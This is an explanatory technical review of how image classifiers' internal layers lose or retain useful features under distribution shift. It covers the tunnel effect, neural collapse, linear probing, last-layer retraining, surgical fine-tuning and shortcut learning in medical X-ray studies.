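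This resembles neural collapse, which *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) describes in networks that keep training after they label every training image correctly. In a fully collapsed network, all images of a class have the same penultimate-layer features, and the class averages are equally far apart. The final classifier's weights line up with these averages, and the network in effect picks the class with the nearest average. Ten equally spaced points span nine dimensions, so a collapsed ten-class representation has rank nine, however many features the layer has.

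Collapse could harm performance on other data. For example, suppose an early layer has a feature for ear length, and "dog" is the only animal among the training classes. Ear length varies among dogs but doesn't affect the label, so later layers can give all dogs the same value. A probe that has to tell rabbits from cats then has less information about ear length. If the layers only shrink the variation, a probe can compensate with larger weights, although it may not find them in a short training run. But if ReLU sets the feature to zero for every animal, a probe can't recover ear length from it.

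High accuracy on the training classes does little to prevent such losses. *Unpacking Softmax* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski et al., 2025) proves that class scores of rank two are enough for any number of classes. For example, 100 class averages could lie evenly spaced around a circle of radius 5,000, with each class given a weight vector of length one that points towards its average. An image at its class average then scores 5,000 for that class and 5,000 × cos 3.6° ≈ 4,990 for each neighbouring class. A lead of ten is enough for a softmax probability above 99.9%, so this network could label all 100 classes with only two features.

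Trained networks don't go that far, but the same study found that training with a high softmax temperature pushes them closer. A softmax with temperature T divides every class score by T before computing the probabilities. When T is high, the first predictions are nearly uniform, and the network needs much larger scores to become confident. The study found that the strongest directions in successive layers then line up, so a few directions grow at every layer while the rest do not. If ten layers each multiply one direction by 1.5 and another by 1.1, the first ends up 22 times as large as the second.

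The table compares ordinary training with training that starts from small scores, which has the same effect as a high temperature. The shortfall is the relative drop in probe accuracy on other data from the best layer to the last layer.

| Network and training data | Rank of scores: ordinary | Rank of scores: small initial scores | Shortfall: ordinary | Shortfall: small initial scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
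| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 9 | 9 | 29% | 54% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 99 | 72 | 16% | 51% |
| ResNet-50, 100 ImageNet classes | 99 | 27 | 5% | 50% |
| ResNet-50, all of ImageNet | 947 | 128 | 5% | 22% |

The shortfall grew even where accuracy on the training classes was comparable. This is better evidence than a correlation across layers, because the last layer got worse for other data when the researchers changed the training. But the rank of the scores can't be the whole explanation, because in the first row the shortfall nearly doubled while the rank stayed at nine. VGG-19 produces small scores from the start, and its shortfall on CIFAR-100 was 58% even with ordinary training. This may be why the tunnel was so clear in that network.

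Neural collapse does not reliably predict accuracy. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that features can collapse on training images but not on test images. In several of its experiments, networks whose features collapsed more in training did worse on both ordinary test images and new tasks.

Collapse can also help a network detect unfamiliar images. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) compares the layers of a 17-layer VGG on four datasets of unseen classes. Layers with stronger collapse tended to have lower probe accuracy (a correlation of −0.60) but to be better at flagging the images as unfamiliar (0.77), because tight clusters leave more room between the known classes. The paper therefore proposes training different layers for the two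 tasks. A penalty keeps the features of different images apart in the main network, and an extra block before the classifier forces them to collapse.

### Networks with little or no tunnel

The first tunnel experiments used images of 32×32 pixels and at most 100 classes. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested whether the effect also occurs under other conditions. They trained 64 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or 100 ImageNet classes, and fitted probes to every layer on eight other datasets. If a_m is the highest probe accuracy at any layer and a_p the accuracy at the penultimate layer, the share of performance retained is

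$$r=100\times\frac{a_p}{a_m}$$

A network whose probes reach 60% accuracy at the best layer and 45% at the penultimate layer retains 75% of its best accuracy. By this measure, 39 of the 64 networks had a strong tunnel, meaning they retained less than 80% on average. Another 13 had a medium tunnel, 8 a weak one, and 4 practically none.

Matched comparisons show what weakens the effect:

| Change | Retained before | Retained after |
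|---|---|---|
| Add random crops and mirror images in training | 64.3% | 78.4% |
| Use an 11-layer VGG instead of a 17-layer one | 69.4% | 89.2% |
| Remove pooling from the first two stages of a VGG (32-pixel images) | 64.9% | 84.4% |

The number of classes also had a large effect. When Harun and colleagues divided 10,000 training images among 10, 50 or 100 classes, the tunnel was much weaker with more classes. Adding images to each of 100 classes made little difference. The effect of class count fits the idea that networks discard whatever the labels don't require, because a network with more classes has to keep more distinctions. The choice between convolutional networks and transformers mattered least of all the variables.

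Higher resolution also helped. In a 17-layer VGG, probe accuracy on other data began to fall at layer 9 with 32-pixel images and at layer 13 with 224-pixel images. The average effect on the retained share was small, but this share does not measure how accurate the best layer is. A network whose probes reach 30% at both the best and the penultimate layer retains 100%, while one that falls from 80% to 72% retains 90%. Resolution had a large effect on a second measure, which combines accuracy on the training classes with accuracy on the other data.

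Harun and colleagues tested the effect of having many weights per training image by comparing an 11-layer VGG, which retained 87.2%, with a ResNet-34, which retained 62.8%. These networks also differ in depth and design, so this comparison does not isolate that effect.

Some of their results also cast doubt on the description of the tunnel as layers that only compress. In the 17-layer VGG with 32-pixel images, accuracy on other data fell from layer 9 onwards, but probes on the training classes did not reach 95% of the final accuracy until layer 14. The layers in between separated the training classes increasingly well while becoming less useful for other data.

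Tests with two successive tasks also gave conflicting results. In a 2023 study, Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. They took the extractor after the second task and fitted a new classifier for the first five classes. Accuracy was 74.4% when the classifier was attached directly to the extractor, but 56.1% with the first task's tunnel in between. Harun and colleagues repeated this with a ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 ImageNet classes. With 32-pixel images, accuracy was 45.6% without the tunnel and 51.4% with it, so the later layers helped in this case.

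Finally, Harun and colleagues examined eight widely used networks pretrained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Six had no tunnel, including two ConvNeXts, and two ResNet-50s had a weak one. The 5% shortfall of the ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 in the earlier table is consistent with these results. By contrast, every network trained on CIFAR had a tunnel. They therefore warn against drawing general conclusions from small datasets and recommend using at least 100 classes and higher-resolution images. In their revised hypothesis, the extractor lengthens as the training data become more diverse, until it takes up the whole network.

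However, the reassuring results from ImageNet may not hold for classifiers with few classes, which are common in practice. Classifiers for Camelyon17, the tissue dataset described earlier, have two.

### Unseen calligraphers and flowers

A probe needs labelled examples of the new classes. Gerritz, Dyballa and Zucker (2024), in *Zero-Shot Generalization Across Architectures for Visual Classification*, instead tested whether unseen classes form separate clusters without any labels. They used more than 100,000 images of Chinese characters by 20 calligraphers. They further trained (fine-tuned) networks pretrained on ImageNet until the networks could identify 15 of the calligraphers with at least 95% accuracy. The other five calligraphers were the unseen classes.

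For each layer, they took its outputs for 500 characters by each unseen artist and divided them into clusters with k-means. This method assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. They then compared the clusters A with the true artists B, using normalised mutual information (NMI):

$$\text{NMI}(A,B)=\frac{2\,I(A;B)}{H(A)+H(B)},\qquad g=\max_i\ \text{NMI}(A_i,B)$$

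Here H is the entropy of a grouping, I is the information that one grouping gives about the other, and i indexes the layers. NMI is 1 if the clusters match the artists exactly and 0 if the two are unrelated. NMI is stricter than accuracy. For example, with two artists and two equal clusters, each with 90% of its characters from one artist, NMI is only 0.53.

Gerritz and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-100. They fine-tuned the networks on 15 of its classes and used five kinds of flower as the unseen classes, because ImageNet has no classes for them. *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization* (Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker, 2024), a longer study by the same team, used the same two datasets and added linear probes. The table gives results from this study. Accuracy is measured on the 15 training classes, while g and probe accuracy are measured on the five unseen ones.

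| Network | Calligraphy: accuracy | Calligraphy: g | Calligraphy: probe | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: g | CIFAR-100: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 (convolutional) | 99% | 0.50 | 96% | 95% | 0.15 | 80% |
| Swin (transformer) | 99% | 0.59 | 93% | 95% | 0.04 | 67% |
| ViT (transformer) | 98% | 0.68 | 97% | 97% | 0.26 | 90% |
| PoolFormer (pooling instead of attention) | 99% | 0.78 | 96% | 93% | 0.22 | 83% |

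On calligraphy, ConvNeXt V2 and PoolFormer were equally accurate on the artists they were trained on, but their g values were 0.50 and 0.78. High accuracy on the training classes therefore didn't ensure that unseen classes formed clear clusters.

A network's features can be useful for classes it wasn't trained on even when g is low. ConvNeXt V2 had a g of only 0.15 on the flowers, but a probe fitted to 500 labelled examples identified 80% of the flowers correctly, where guessing would give 20%. The features still contained much of the information needed to tell the flowers apart, but k-means couldn't recover it. The probe results therefore don't support Dyballa and colleagues' interpretation of a low g as a sign that the features would be of no use for new classes. A low g is a problem mainly when there are no labels for those classes.

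Neither study found one best layer for all networks. The highest g was in the early layers of ViT, the middle of ResNet-50 and the final stage of Swin. Each network's best layer was usually the same on both datasets, which suggests that it depends on the architecture. These networks were pretrained on ImageNet before fine-tuning, unlike those in the first tunnel experiments, so there is less reason to expect a common pattern.

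During fine-tuning, accuracy on the training classes rose, while the measure g for the unseen classes often levelled off and, in most networks, fell at least once. A single fall may be only a fluctuation, but the results show that the most accurate version of a network need not be the one that best separates unseen classes.

### Familiar tasks on shifted images

The features that help with unseen classes may not be the ones that matter when familiar objects look different. A few studies have examined internal features in the second case.

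In *Towards out-of-distribution generalization in large-scale astronomical surveys*, Gondhalekar, Hassan and colleagues (2023) used convolutional networks to estimate properties of the universe from simulated maps. This is a regression task, with numbers as outputs instead of classes. The shift is a change of simulator between training and testing, from IllustrisTNG to SIMBA or the reverse.

They measured how alike two layers are by centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X contain one layer's outputs for m maps, with one row per map, and let Y contain another layer's outputs for the same maps. Then

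$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle K,L\rangle}{\sqrt{\langle K,K\rangle\,\langle L,L\rangle}},\qquad K=HXX^{\top}H,\quad L=HYY^{\top}H$$

Each entry of XXᵀ measures how similar the layer's outputs are for two maps. The matrix H = I − 11ᵀ/m subtracts the averages from these values, and ⟨K, L⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. CKA is therefore high when pairs of maps that produce similar outputs in one layer also do so in the other. If each layer had only one feature, CKA would equal the square of the correlation between the two features.

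One network learned to estimate the density of matter and how clumpy it is from gas temperature maps made by the IllustrisTNG simulator. On new maps from the same simulator, its R² was 0.99 for density and 0.98 for clumpiness, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always giving the average. On maps from a different simulator, SIMBA, R² fell to 0.16 for density and −10.61 for clumpiness, so the squared errors for clumpiness were more than eleven times as large as those from always giving the average. The outputs of different layers also became much more alike on the SIMBA maps, as if the later layers were hardly changing the representation.

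Another network was trained on SIMBA maps of total matter. On IllustrisTNG maps, its R² values stayed at 0.99 and 0.98, and its layers remained about as distinct from one another as on the SIMBA maps.

The study is small, with two kinds of map and 50 maps of each kind for the CKA calculation. The shift also appears to be smaller in the matter maps, which could explain both the better estimates and the more distinct layers. Gondhalekar and colleagues leave for future work whether the similarity between layers causes the errors. Layers can also be similar when a network performs well. The layers in the tunnel of a fully connected network were alike even on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, where the network's performance had not declined. A change in the similarity between layers from ordinary to shifted data would be more informative than high similarity alone.

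In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) looked at single neurons, the individual features within a layer. They trained networks to recognise both an object's category and its viewpoint, but left some combinations out of the training data. A network might see one car model from the front and another from the side, then have to recognise the first from the side. Their datasets included photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable and 15,000 realistic computer-generated pictures of cars.

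For each neuron, they computed the average activity a_ij for category i and viewpoint j, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The neuron's preferred category i* is the one with the highest average activity. If â is this average and ā the average for all other categories, the neuron's selectivity S, its invariance to viewpoint I and its specialisation Γ are

$$S=\frac{\hat a-\bar a}{\hat a+\bar a},\qquad I=1-\big(\max_j a_{i^*j}-\min_j a_{i^*j}\big),\qquad \Gamma=\sqrt{S\,I}$$

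Suppose a neuron's activity for its preferred car is 0.9 from the front, 0.9 from the side and 0.3 from behind, and 0.1 for all other cars. Its selectivity is (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.7 + 0.1) = 0.75, but its invariance is only 0.4, so its specialisation is 0.55. A second neuron with an activity of 0.7 from all three sides has the same selectivity and an invariance of 1, so its specialisation is 0.87. The second neuron's response to the car would still be useful from a viewpoint missing from the training data. Neurons can also specialise in viewpoint, in which case selectivity is measured for the viewpoint and invariance across cars.

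When the training images covered more combinations, with the total number of images unchanged, accuracy on unseen combinations rose substantially. Accuracy on the combinations seen in training fell somewhat, because each category had become more varied. Specialisation rose along with accuracy on unseen combinations. However, Madan and colleagues computed specialisation over the whole grid of categories and viewpoints, and a neuron that stops responding at an unseen viewpoint has lower invariance by definition. Specialisation therefore partly measures the same success it is supposed to explain.

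They also compared one network for both tasks with two separate networks. The separate networks had more specialised neurons and did much better on unseen combinations, but no better on familiar ones. Doubling the width of the shared network made little difference, so the advantage didn't come from extra neurons. The separate networks probably did better because a network trained only on categories can discard information about viewpoint. Discarding information can therefore help with familiar objects in new poses, but can hurt when the classes are new. A fall in probe accuracy on unseen classes doesn't show that a network has become worse at recognising the classes it was trained on.

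*Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) found that the last layer isn't always the best one to probe for shifted images of known classes either. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in transformers. The study fitted probes at several points inside each block (a transformer's equivalent of a layer) of 15 pretrained vision transformers, using 18 datasets. Among models with 307 million weights, probing the best point instead of the usual final output raised accuracy by an average of 4.4 percentage points in an older supervised transformer and 1.7 points in DINOv3. Depth accounted for only part of the gain. Across all 15 models, probing the usual output of the best block recovered 32% of the possible gain, while probing the hidden activations of the last block recovered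 42%.

Odonnat and colleagues fitted probes to clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on corrupted ones. As the corruption became more severe, the best point moved to earlier blocks and its advantage over the final output grew. The advantage was smaller in models with more pretraining, but these models also differed in architecture, training objective and data, and the researchers call their findings observational. Because the probes learned only from clean images, their errors on corrupted ones don't prove that the corruption erased the differences between classes.

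## Are the useful features gone, or does the final classifier misread them?

When a network mislabels many shifted images of familiar classes, the output of its penultimate layer may lack the features that separate those classes. Or the features may still be there, but the final classifier gives them the wrong weights. Training a new final classifier can fix only the second problem.

### One score, two faults

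Suppose a penultimate layer has two features. The bird feature b is +1 for a water bird and −1 for a land bird, and the background feature g is +1 for water and −1 for land. The final classifier computes

$$z=b+2g$$

and predicts "water bird" when z is positive. A water bird on land gets 1 − 2 = −1, so the network calls it a land bird. On a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations, the network labels every matching picture correctly and every mismatched one wrongly, so its accuracy is 50%.

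Suppose a second network has the same final classifier, but b = 0 for every picture. Its score is 2g, which has the same sign as b + 2g in all four cases, so the two networks give every picture the same label. Their accuracies are therefore equal, both overall and in each group. But a new final classifier that ignores g would raise the accuracy of the network with the working bird feature to 100%, while no choice of classifier weights would raise the second network's accuracy above 50%.

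Linear probes can distinguish missing features from misread ones. Researchers can fit one probe on labelled shifted images and another on in-distribution images, then test both on new shifted images. If only the first does well, the layer still separates the classes, but in-distribution data lead to the wrong weights. If both do badly, the layer may no longer separate the classes linearly, or the images may simply be hard to recognise. A better score from an earlier layer, or from a whole network trained on shifted images, would rule out hard images as the explanation.

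Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, trained a ResNet-50 on images from several sources, froze it, and fitted a new linear classifier with the help of labelled images from one more source. For comparison, they trained a whole network with the same extra images. On new images from the added source, the linear classifier usually did about as well as the whole network, though on a few sources it was about five points behind. It did much worse on features from a network with only general pretraining, so the number of features alone doesn't explain its success.

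### Retraining only the final classifier

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether networks with low worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA had still learned useful features. They trained ResNet-50s in the ordinary way, then replaced the final classifier with one fitted on held-out images, with equal numbers from each group, and left all other weights unchanged. For Waterbirds they had only about 500 such images to fit weights for 2,048 features, so they used a penalty that sets many weights to zero and averaged ten classifiers fitted on different balanced subsets.

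The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after this step. The averages weight each group by its share of the training data.

| Dataset and starting point | Worst group: before | Worst group: after | Average: before | Average: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, pretrained on ImageNet | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA, pretrained on ImageNet | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| Waterbirds, from scratch | 6.9 | 53.9 | 88.0 | 62.6 |
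| CelebA, from scratch | 39.8 | 85.0 | 95.7 | 87.6 |

Replacing only the final classifier's weights recovered most of the worst-group accuracy in the pretrained networks, so the useful features were still present but the classifier had weighted them badly. Average accuracy fell slightly because the background (or, in CelebA, the person's gender) does help predict the label when the groups appear in their training proportions.

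The Waterbirds network trained from scratch, by contrast, got barely half of the worst group right, even with its final classifier trained on balanced data. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this to the small training set, which makes it hard to learn good features from scratch. A network pretrained on ImageNet and never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.7% in the worst group with a new final classifier. Most of the useful bird features therefore existed before training on Waterbirds, and the pretrained network's success there mainly shows that training with a shortcut didn't erase them. CelebA is better evidence that a network can learn the intended cue alongside the shortcut, since the version trained from scratch recovered almost as well as the pretrained one.

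Kirichenko and colleagues also tested pretrained networks without refitting anything, by placing the test birds on plain grey. A network trained with 95% matching backgrounds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test pictures and 93.7% on grey. With 100% matching backgrounds in training, the accuracies were 38.4% and 94%. The class score for a whole picture was close to the score for the bird alone plus the score for the background alone, much as in the invented example, so removing the background leaves the bird's contribution to decide the label.

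Sometimes the useful features are missing. Kirichenko and colleagues reused the joined images of Shah and colleagues, in which a handwritten digit sits next to a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a probe fitted to the network's features on balanced data distinguished cars from trucks nearly as well as a network trained on the photographs alone. When the digit always matched, the probe did about as badly as one fitted to a network trained only on digits, which reached 61.4%. A few mismatched examples were therefore enough for the network to learn features of the vehicle, though it still relied more on the digit.

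Both explanations partly account for the network's reliance on texture. Fitting only a new final classifier to Stylized-ImageNet, a set of pictures redrawn in the style of paintings, raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%. Geirhos and colleagues reached 81% by training the whole network on those pictures. The ordinary network therefore has some shape features that its final classifier underuses, but reweighting them can't replace the features that a network learns when texture doesn't help it classify the pictures.

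### Why the retraining data matter

The new classifier needs data with enough examples where the shortcut fails. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated earlier reports that retraining helps even when the held-out data is as unbalanced as the training set. Their first hypothesis was neural collapse, in which the features of each class's training images converge to an average, here dominated by the largest group. A classifier fitted to fresh, uncollapsed features might then do better. They found no strong evidence of collapse within the usual length of training, or even after more than three times as many steps.

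They then varied the ratio of minority to majority images from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and for the retraining. Retraining gave significant gains only when its data were better balanced than the original training data, and it did harm when they were worse balanced. At any ratio, a network with a retrained final classifier had about the same worst-group accuracy as a whole network trained at that ratio. We would expect this if the features can support either cue and the final classifier's weights follow the data. Retraining therefore can't help much unless somebody knows which group each image belongs to, or finds a stand-in for the groups.

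Refitting the classifier also works better with images the network has not already trained on. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the CelebA classifier on a balanced subset of the original training pictures, worst-group accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 88.3% when they used held-out pictures. They then removed blond men, the smallest group, from the first stage of training and used those pictures only to refit the classifier. Worst-group accuracy rose to 89.0%, even though the network had learned its features without any pictures of blond men in its CelebA training.

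Their explanation is that training changes the features a network computes for its training images. A large network can memorise the few pictures of blond men in its training set and give them features that make them easy to label. New pictures of blond men don't get such features, so a classifier fitted to the memorised pictures learns from examples unlike the ones it will have to classify.

### Classifiers on earlier layers

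If memorised and new images differ most at the penultimate layer, a classifier might work better on an earlier one. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* tests this on a wide range of shifts. The method freezes a trained network and fits a linear classifier to the full, unpooled output of each layer. It then picks the earlier layer whose classifier does best on a validation set and discards everything above it. It divides a ResNet into eight layers, with the eighth as the penultimate one.

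The datasets cover four kinds of shift:

- Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiCelebA, a version of the face dataset with several shortcuts, change the proportions of groups.
- Coloured digits have a colour that predicts the label in training but not in testing.
- CIFAR-10-C and its 100-class counterpart add noise, blur and other corruptions.
- ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, silhouettes and pictures with conflicting shape and texture stand for natural images and changes of style.

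The study fits the classifiers in two ways, which together make up the test described above. One set learns only from the network's original, in-distribution training data. The other learns from shifted data, which for the first three datasets means balanced held-out images. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent:

| Dataset | In-distribution data: penultimate layer | In-distribution data: best earlier layer | Balanced data: penultimate layer | Balanced data: best earlier layer |
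|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4 | 87.1 | 92.9 | 93.0 |
| CelebA | 56.0 | 82.0 | 88.6 | 89.7 |
| MultiCelebA | 20.8 | 46.0 | 76.4 | 79.6 |

With in-distribution data, moving to an earlier layer gained between 8 and 26 points. But with balanced data, the penultimate layer was almost as good as the best earlier one on Waterbirds and CelebA, and three points behind on MultiCelebA, so the useful features were still present in the penultimate layer. The earlier layers helped because the original training data led to better classifier weights on their representations.

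On other shifts, the penultimate layer had lost useful information. When the researchers fitted probes to a ResNet-18's layers using coloured digits from the shifted distribution, the probe on the best earlier layer was 16.8 points more accurate than the one on the penultimate layer. Colour had predicted the training labels better than the digit did, and the later layers apparently kept the colour but lost much of the information about the digit.

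Corruption also reduced the information that probes could recover from the last layers. At the strongest level of CIFAR-10-C, probes fitted on corrupted images reached 75.7% accuracy two layers before the penultimate layer and 70.3% at the penultimate layer itself. Earlier layers have more features, which might have given their probes an advantage, but the gap was still 4.7 points after the researchers cut every layer down to 512 features. Small nonlinear probes didn't close it either, so the limits of linear probes don't fully explain it. On the 100-class version, the gap was only about one point.

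### The sensitivity score

To explain the gains with in-distribution data, the study measures how differently each layer represents training and test images of the same group. Write r_l(x) for the output of layer l on image x. The average squared distance between two sets of images at that layer is

$$\text{dist}_l(D_1,D_2)=\frac{1}{|D_1||D_2|}\sum_{i,j}\big\|r_l(x_i)-r_l(x_j)\big\|^2$$

with x_i from D₁ and x_j from D₂. For a group g, the sensitivity score compares the distance between training and test images with the distance among the training images:

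$$\text{sens}_l=\left|\,1-\frac{\text{dist}_l(D_{\text{train},g},\,D_{\text{test},g})}{\text{dist}_l(D_{\text{train},g},\,D_{\text{train},g})}\right|$$

A score of 0 means that new images are as far from the training images as the training images are from one another. Suppose the training pictures of blond men are 4 apart on average in the penultimate layer, and new pictures of blond men are 10 away from them. The score for that layer is |1 − 10/4| = 1.5. If the two distances are 20 and 22 in an earlier layer, the score there is only 0.1.

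In CelebA and MultiCelebA, the scores of small groups were much higher in the penultimate layer than in the earlier ones, while large groups had lower scores. For these datasets, memorisation seems a better description of this pattern than the study's term, sensitivity to distribution shift. The score compares blond men in one set with blond men in the other, and the shift changes only how many of them there are. The pictures are of the same kind in both sets, so a high score mostly reflects how the network treats images it was trained on. That agrees with what Kirichenko and colleagues found when they reused training pictures.

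For corrupted images, the measure does concern a change in the images themselves. The study also compares each feature's distribution on clean and corrupted data, and finds that layers whose features change more tend to have lower accuracy. This correlation across layers doesn't establish that the change in the features causes the errors.

### Limits of the method

The gains said to need only in-distribution data still depended on shifted data, because the researchers chose the layer and the training settings using a shifted validation set. Someone without such a set would have little reason to choose an earlier layer, since accuracy on in-distribution images was nearly always highest at the end of the network. Refitting the final classifier on the same unbalanced training data also raised worst-group accuracy, from 74.9% to 79.4% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 56.0% on CelebA. The study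 does not explain these increases, but the choice of settings may account for part of them.

Gains were small on the shifts that matter most for general photographs. With in-distribution data, the best earlier layer was ahead by an average of 0.91 points on ImageNet-A and 0.34 on ImageNet-R, and by about 2 points on silhouettes and conflicting cues. For these sets, the researchers used the test images to choose the layer, which favours the method, so a gain of 0.34 points is hard to distinguish from none. On CIFAR-10-C, where they used separate validation images, the average gains were 2 to 5 points.

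Transformers also gained little from using an earlier layer. With probes fitted on shifted data, their best earlier layer beat the last layer by 1.1 points on coloured digits and 1.3 on CIFAR-10-C, and trailed it by 0.2 points on the 100-class version. The training data may matter as much as the architecture. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) probed a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, using labelled images from each new dataset. The further a dataset seemed from the pretraining data, the worse the deepest layers did compared with the middle ones. After they trained the whole transformer on the new dataset, the last layers were best again.

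### Repairing one block at a time

Another way to locate the damage is to retrain different parts of a network on a small labelled set of shifted images and see which repair works best. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, did this for ResNets, tuning one block of layers at a time and keeping the rest fixed. The table gives accuracy in per cent on new shifted images:

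| Test data | No tuning | All layers tuned | Best single part tuned | Which part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (corruptions) | 52.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 | First block |
| ImageNet-C (corruptions) | 18.2 | 50.7 | 51.6 | First block |
| Entity-30 (new subclasses, such as other vegetables) | 58.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 | A middle block |
| CIFAR-10 with the class labels in reverse order | 0 | 85.9 | 93.8 | Final classifier |

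On Waterbirds and CelebA, tuning the final classifier also worked best, as Kirichenko and colleagues found. Tuning one part can beat tuning everything because the shifted set is small. With more weights to adjust, the network overfits the new images and loses learned information that was still correct. On CIFAR-10-C, this advantage shrank as the number of labelled images grew.

Lee and colleagues explain the pattern with a two-layer network, f(x) = vᵀφ(Bx), where φ is ReLU, B holds the first-layer weights and v is the final classifier. If a corruption turns every input x into Ax, where A is an invertible matrix, first-layer weights of BA⁻¹ reproduce the original features exactly, because BA⁻¹Ax = Bx. Changing only v may not be enough. For example, if the network has a single positive input and B = 1, a shift that multiplies the input by −1 makes ReLU set the penultimate feature to 0 for every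 image, so no final classifier can recover anything from it. The pixels still contain all the information, and a first-layer weight of −1 would restore the feature. If the shift instead multiplies the correct outputs by a constant t, replacing v with tv is enough.

Camelyon17, the set of tissue slides from different hospitals, seems to combine both faults. Lee and colleagues tested a pretrained transformer that scored 86.2% on slides from the new hospital without tuning. A new final classifier raised accuracy to 90.1%, while tuning only the first layer instead, which turns image patches into features, raised it to 95.6%. They suggest that the hospitals differ mainly in lighting, which an early layer can correct.

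However, success in tuning a late block doesn't prove that its features were at fault, because a block can learn to compensate for errors in the layer that follows it. In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues added random noise to the weights of one part of a trained ResNet-26 and then tuned each part separately. When they damaged the first block, tuning that block restored accuracy to 92.5%, while tuning the final classifier gave only 33.7%. But when they damaged the final classifier, tuning the last block of convolutions worked as well as tuning the classifier, with accuracies of 92.0% and 91.8%.

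## Why does an ordinary test set miss the failure?

Retraining part of a network on shifted images helps only if people know that the network fails on them. An ordinary test set often doesn't reveal the failure, because its images come from the same source as the training images, so shortcuts the network learned in training work on them too. The test score is also an average, so it can stay high even when the network does very badly on a small group of images.

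### Shortcuts that also work on the test set

When researchers randomly split one collection of images into a training set and a test set, a cue that predicts the label in the training set predicts it about as well in the test set. Suppose one network recognises the animal and labels 85% of images correctly, while another uses only the background, which matches the label in 95% of the collection. The background network scores ten points higher on the test set. If later images show two kinds of animal equally often on each of two backgrounds, its accuracy drops to 50%, while the other network stays at 85%. Developers use test scores to choose between networks, so they would tend to pick the one that relies on the background.

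Medical researchers often split data by patient so that images of one person don't appear in both the training set and the test set. But the two sets still share scanners, imaging protocols, patient demographics and labelling procedures, as Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*.

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019) measured how much a test score can depend on patient traits and hospital variables. The researchers trained networks on 17,587 X-rays and reported the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen image with a fracture a higher score than a randomly chosen image without one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.78 on a random test set and 0.67 on a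 test set that balanced fracture risk across patient traits. When the researchers also balanced hospital variables, including the scanner model and whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority, it fell to 0.52, no better than chance. The scanner model is not evidence about the bone, though some patient traits may be legitimate signs of fracture risk.

### Pneumonia networks inside and outside their hospitals

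The pneumonia classifier mentioned earlier, which had learned to recognise hospitals, comes from a study that compared the two kinds of test directly. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They split the NIH and Mount Sinai images by patient and kept all the Indiana images for testing. Each network was a DenseNet-121, a convolutional design, pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives AUCs:

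| Training images | New patients, same source | The other training hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The networks did significantly worse outside their own hospitals in three of the five comparisons. The exceptions were the two single-hospital networks when tested on the Indiana images. Only 39 of those images show pneumonia, so the margin of error is about 0.08 either way, and the study could have missed a moderate drop in performance there.

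The 0.931 looks like a benefit of training on more data. But the same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai test images alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones, about the same as the networks trained on one hospital. The gain comes from comparing images across hospitals. Pneumonia appears in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of NIH's. At these rates, about 73% of the pairs that the AUC counts consist of a Mount Sinai image with pneumonia and an NIH image without it. A rule that gives every Mount Sinai image the higher score gets all of these pairs right without using the lungs at all. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, so the rule produces a tie, which counts as half. Together this makes

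$$0.73+\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.25\approx 0.86$$

Zech and colleagues tested this rule and measured an AUC of 0.861.

A network can easily learn such a rule. When Zech and colleagues trained one to name the hospital, it identified more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images correctly. On average, 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so the network didn't need the metal token that technicians place beside the patient. Using images from only one hospital doesn't remove the problem. Another network, using X-rays from portable scanners, distinguished Mount Sinai's ward patients from its emergency patients without error. The two departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% among ward patients and 32.8% among emergency patients.

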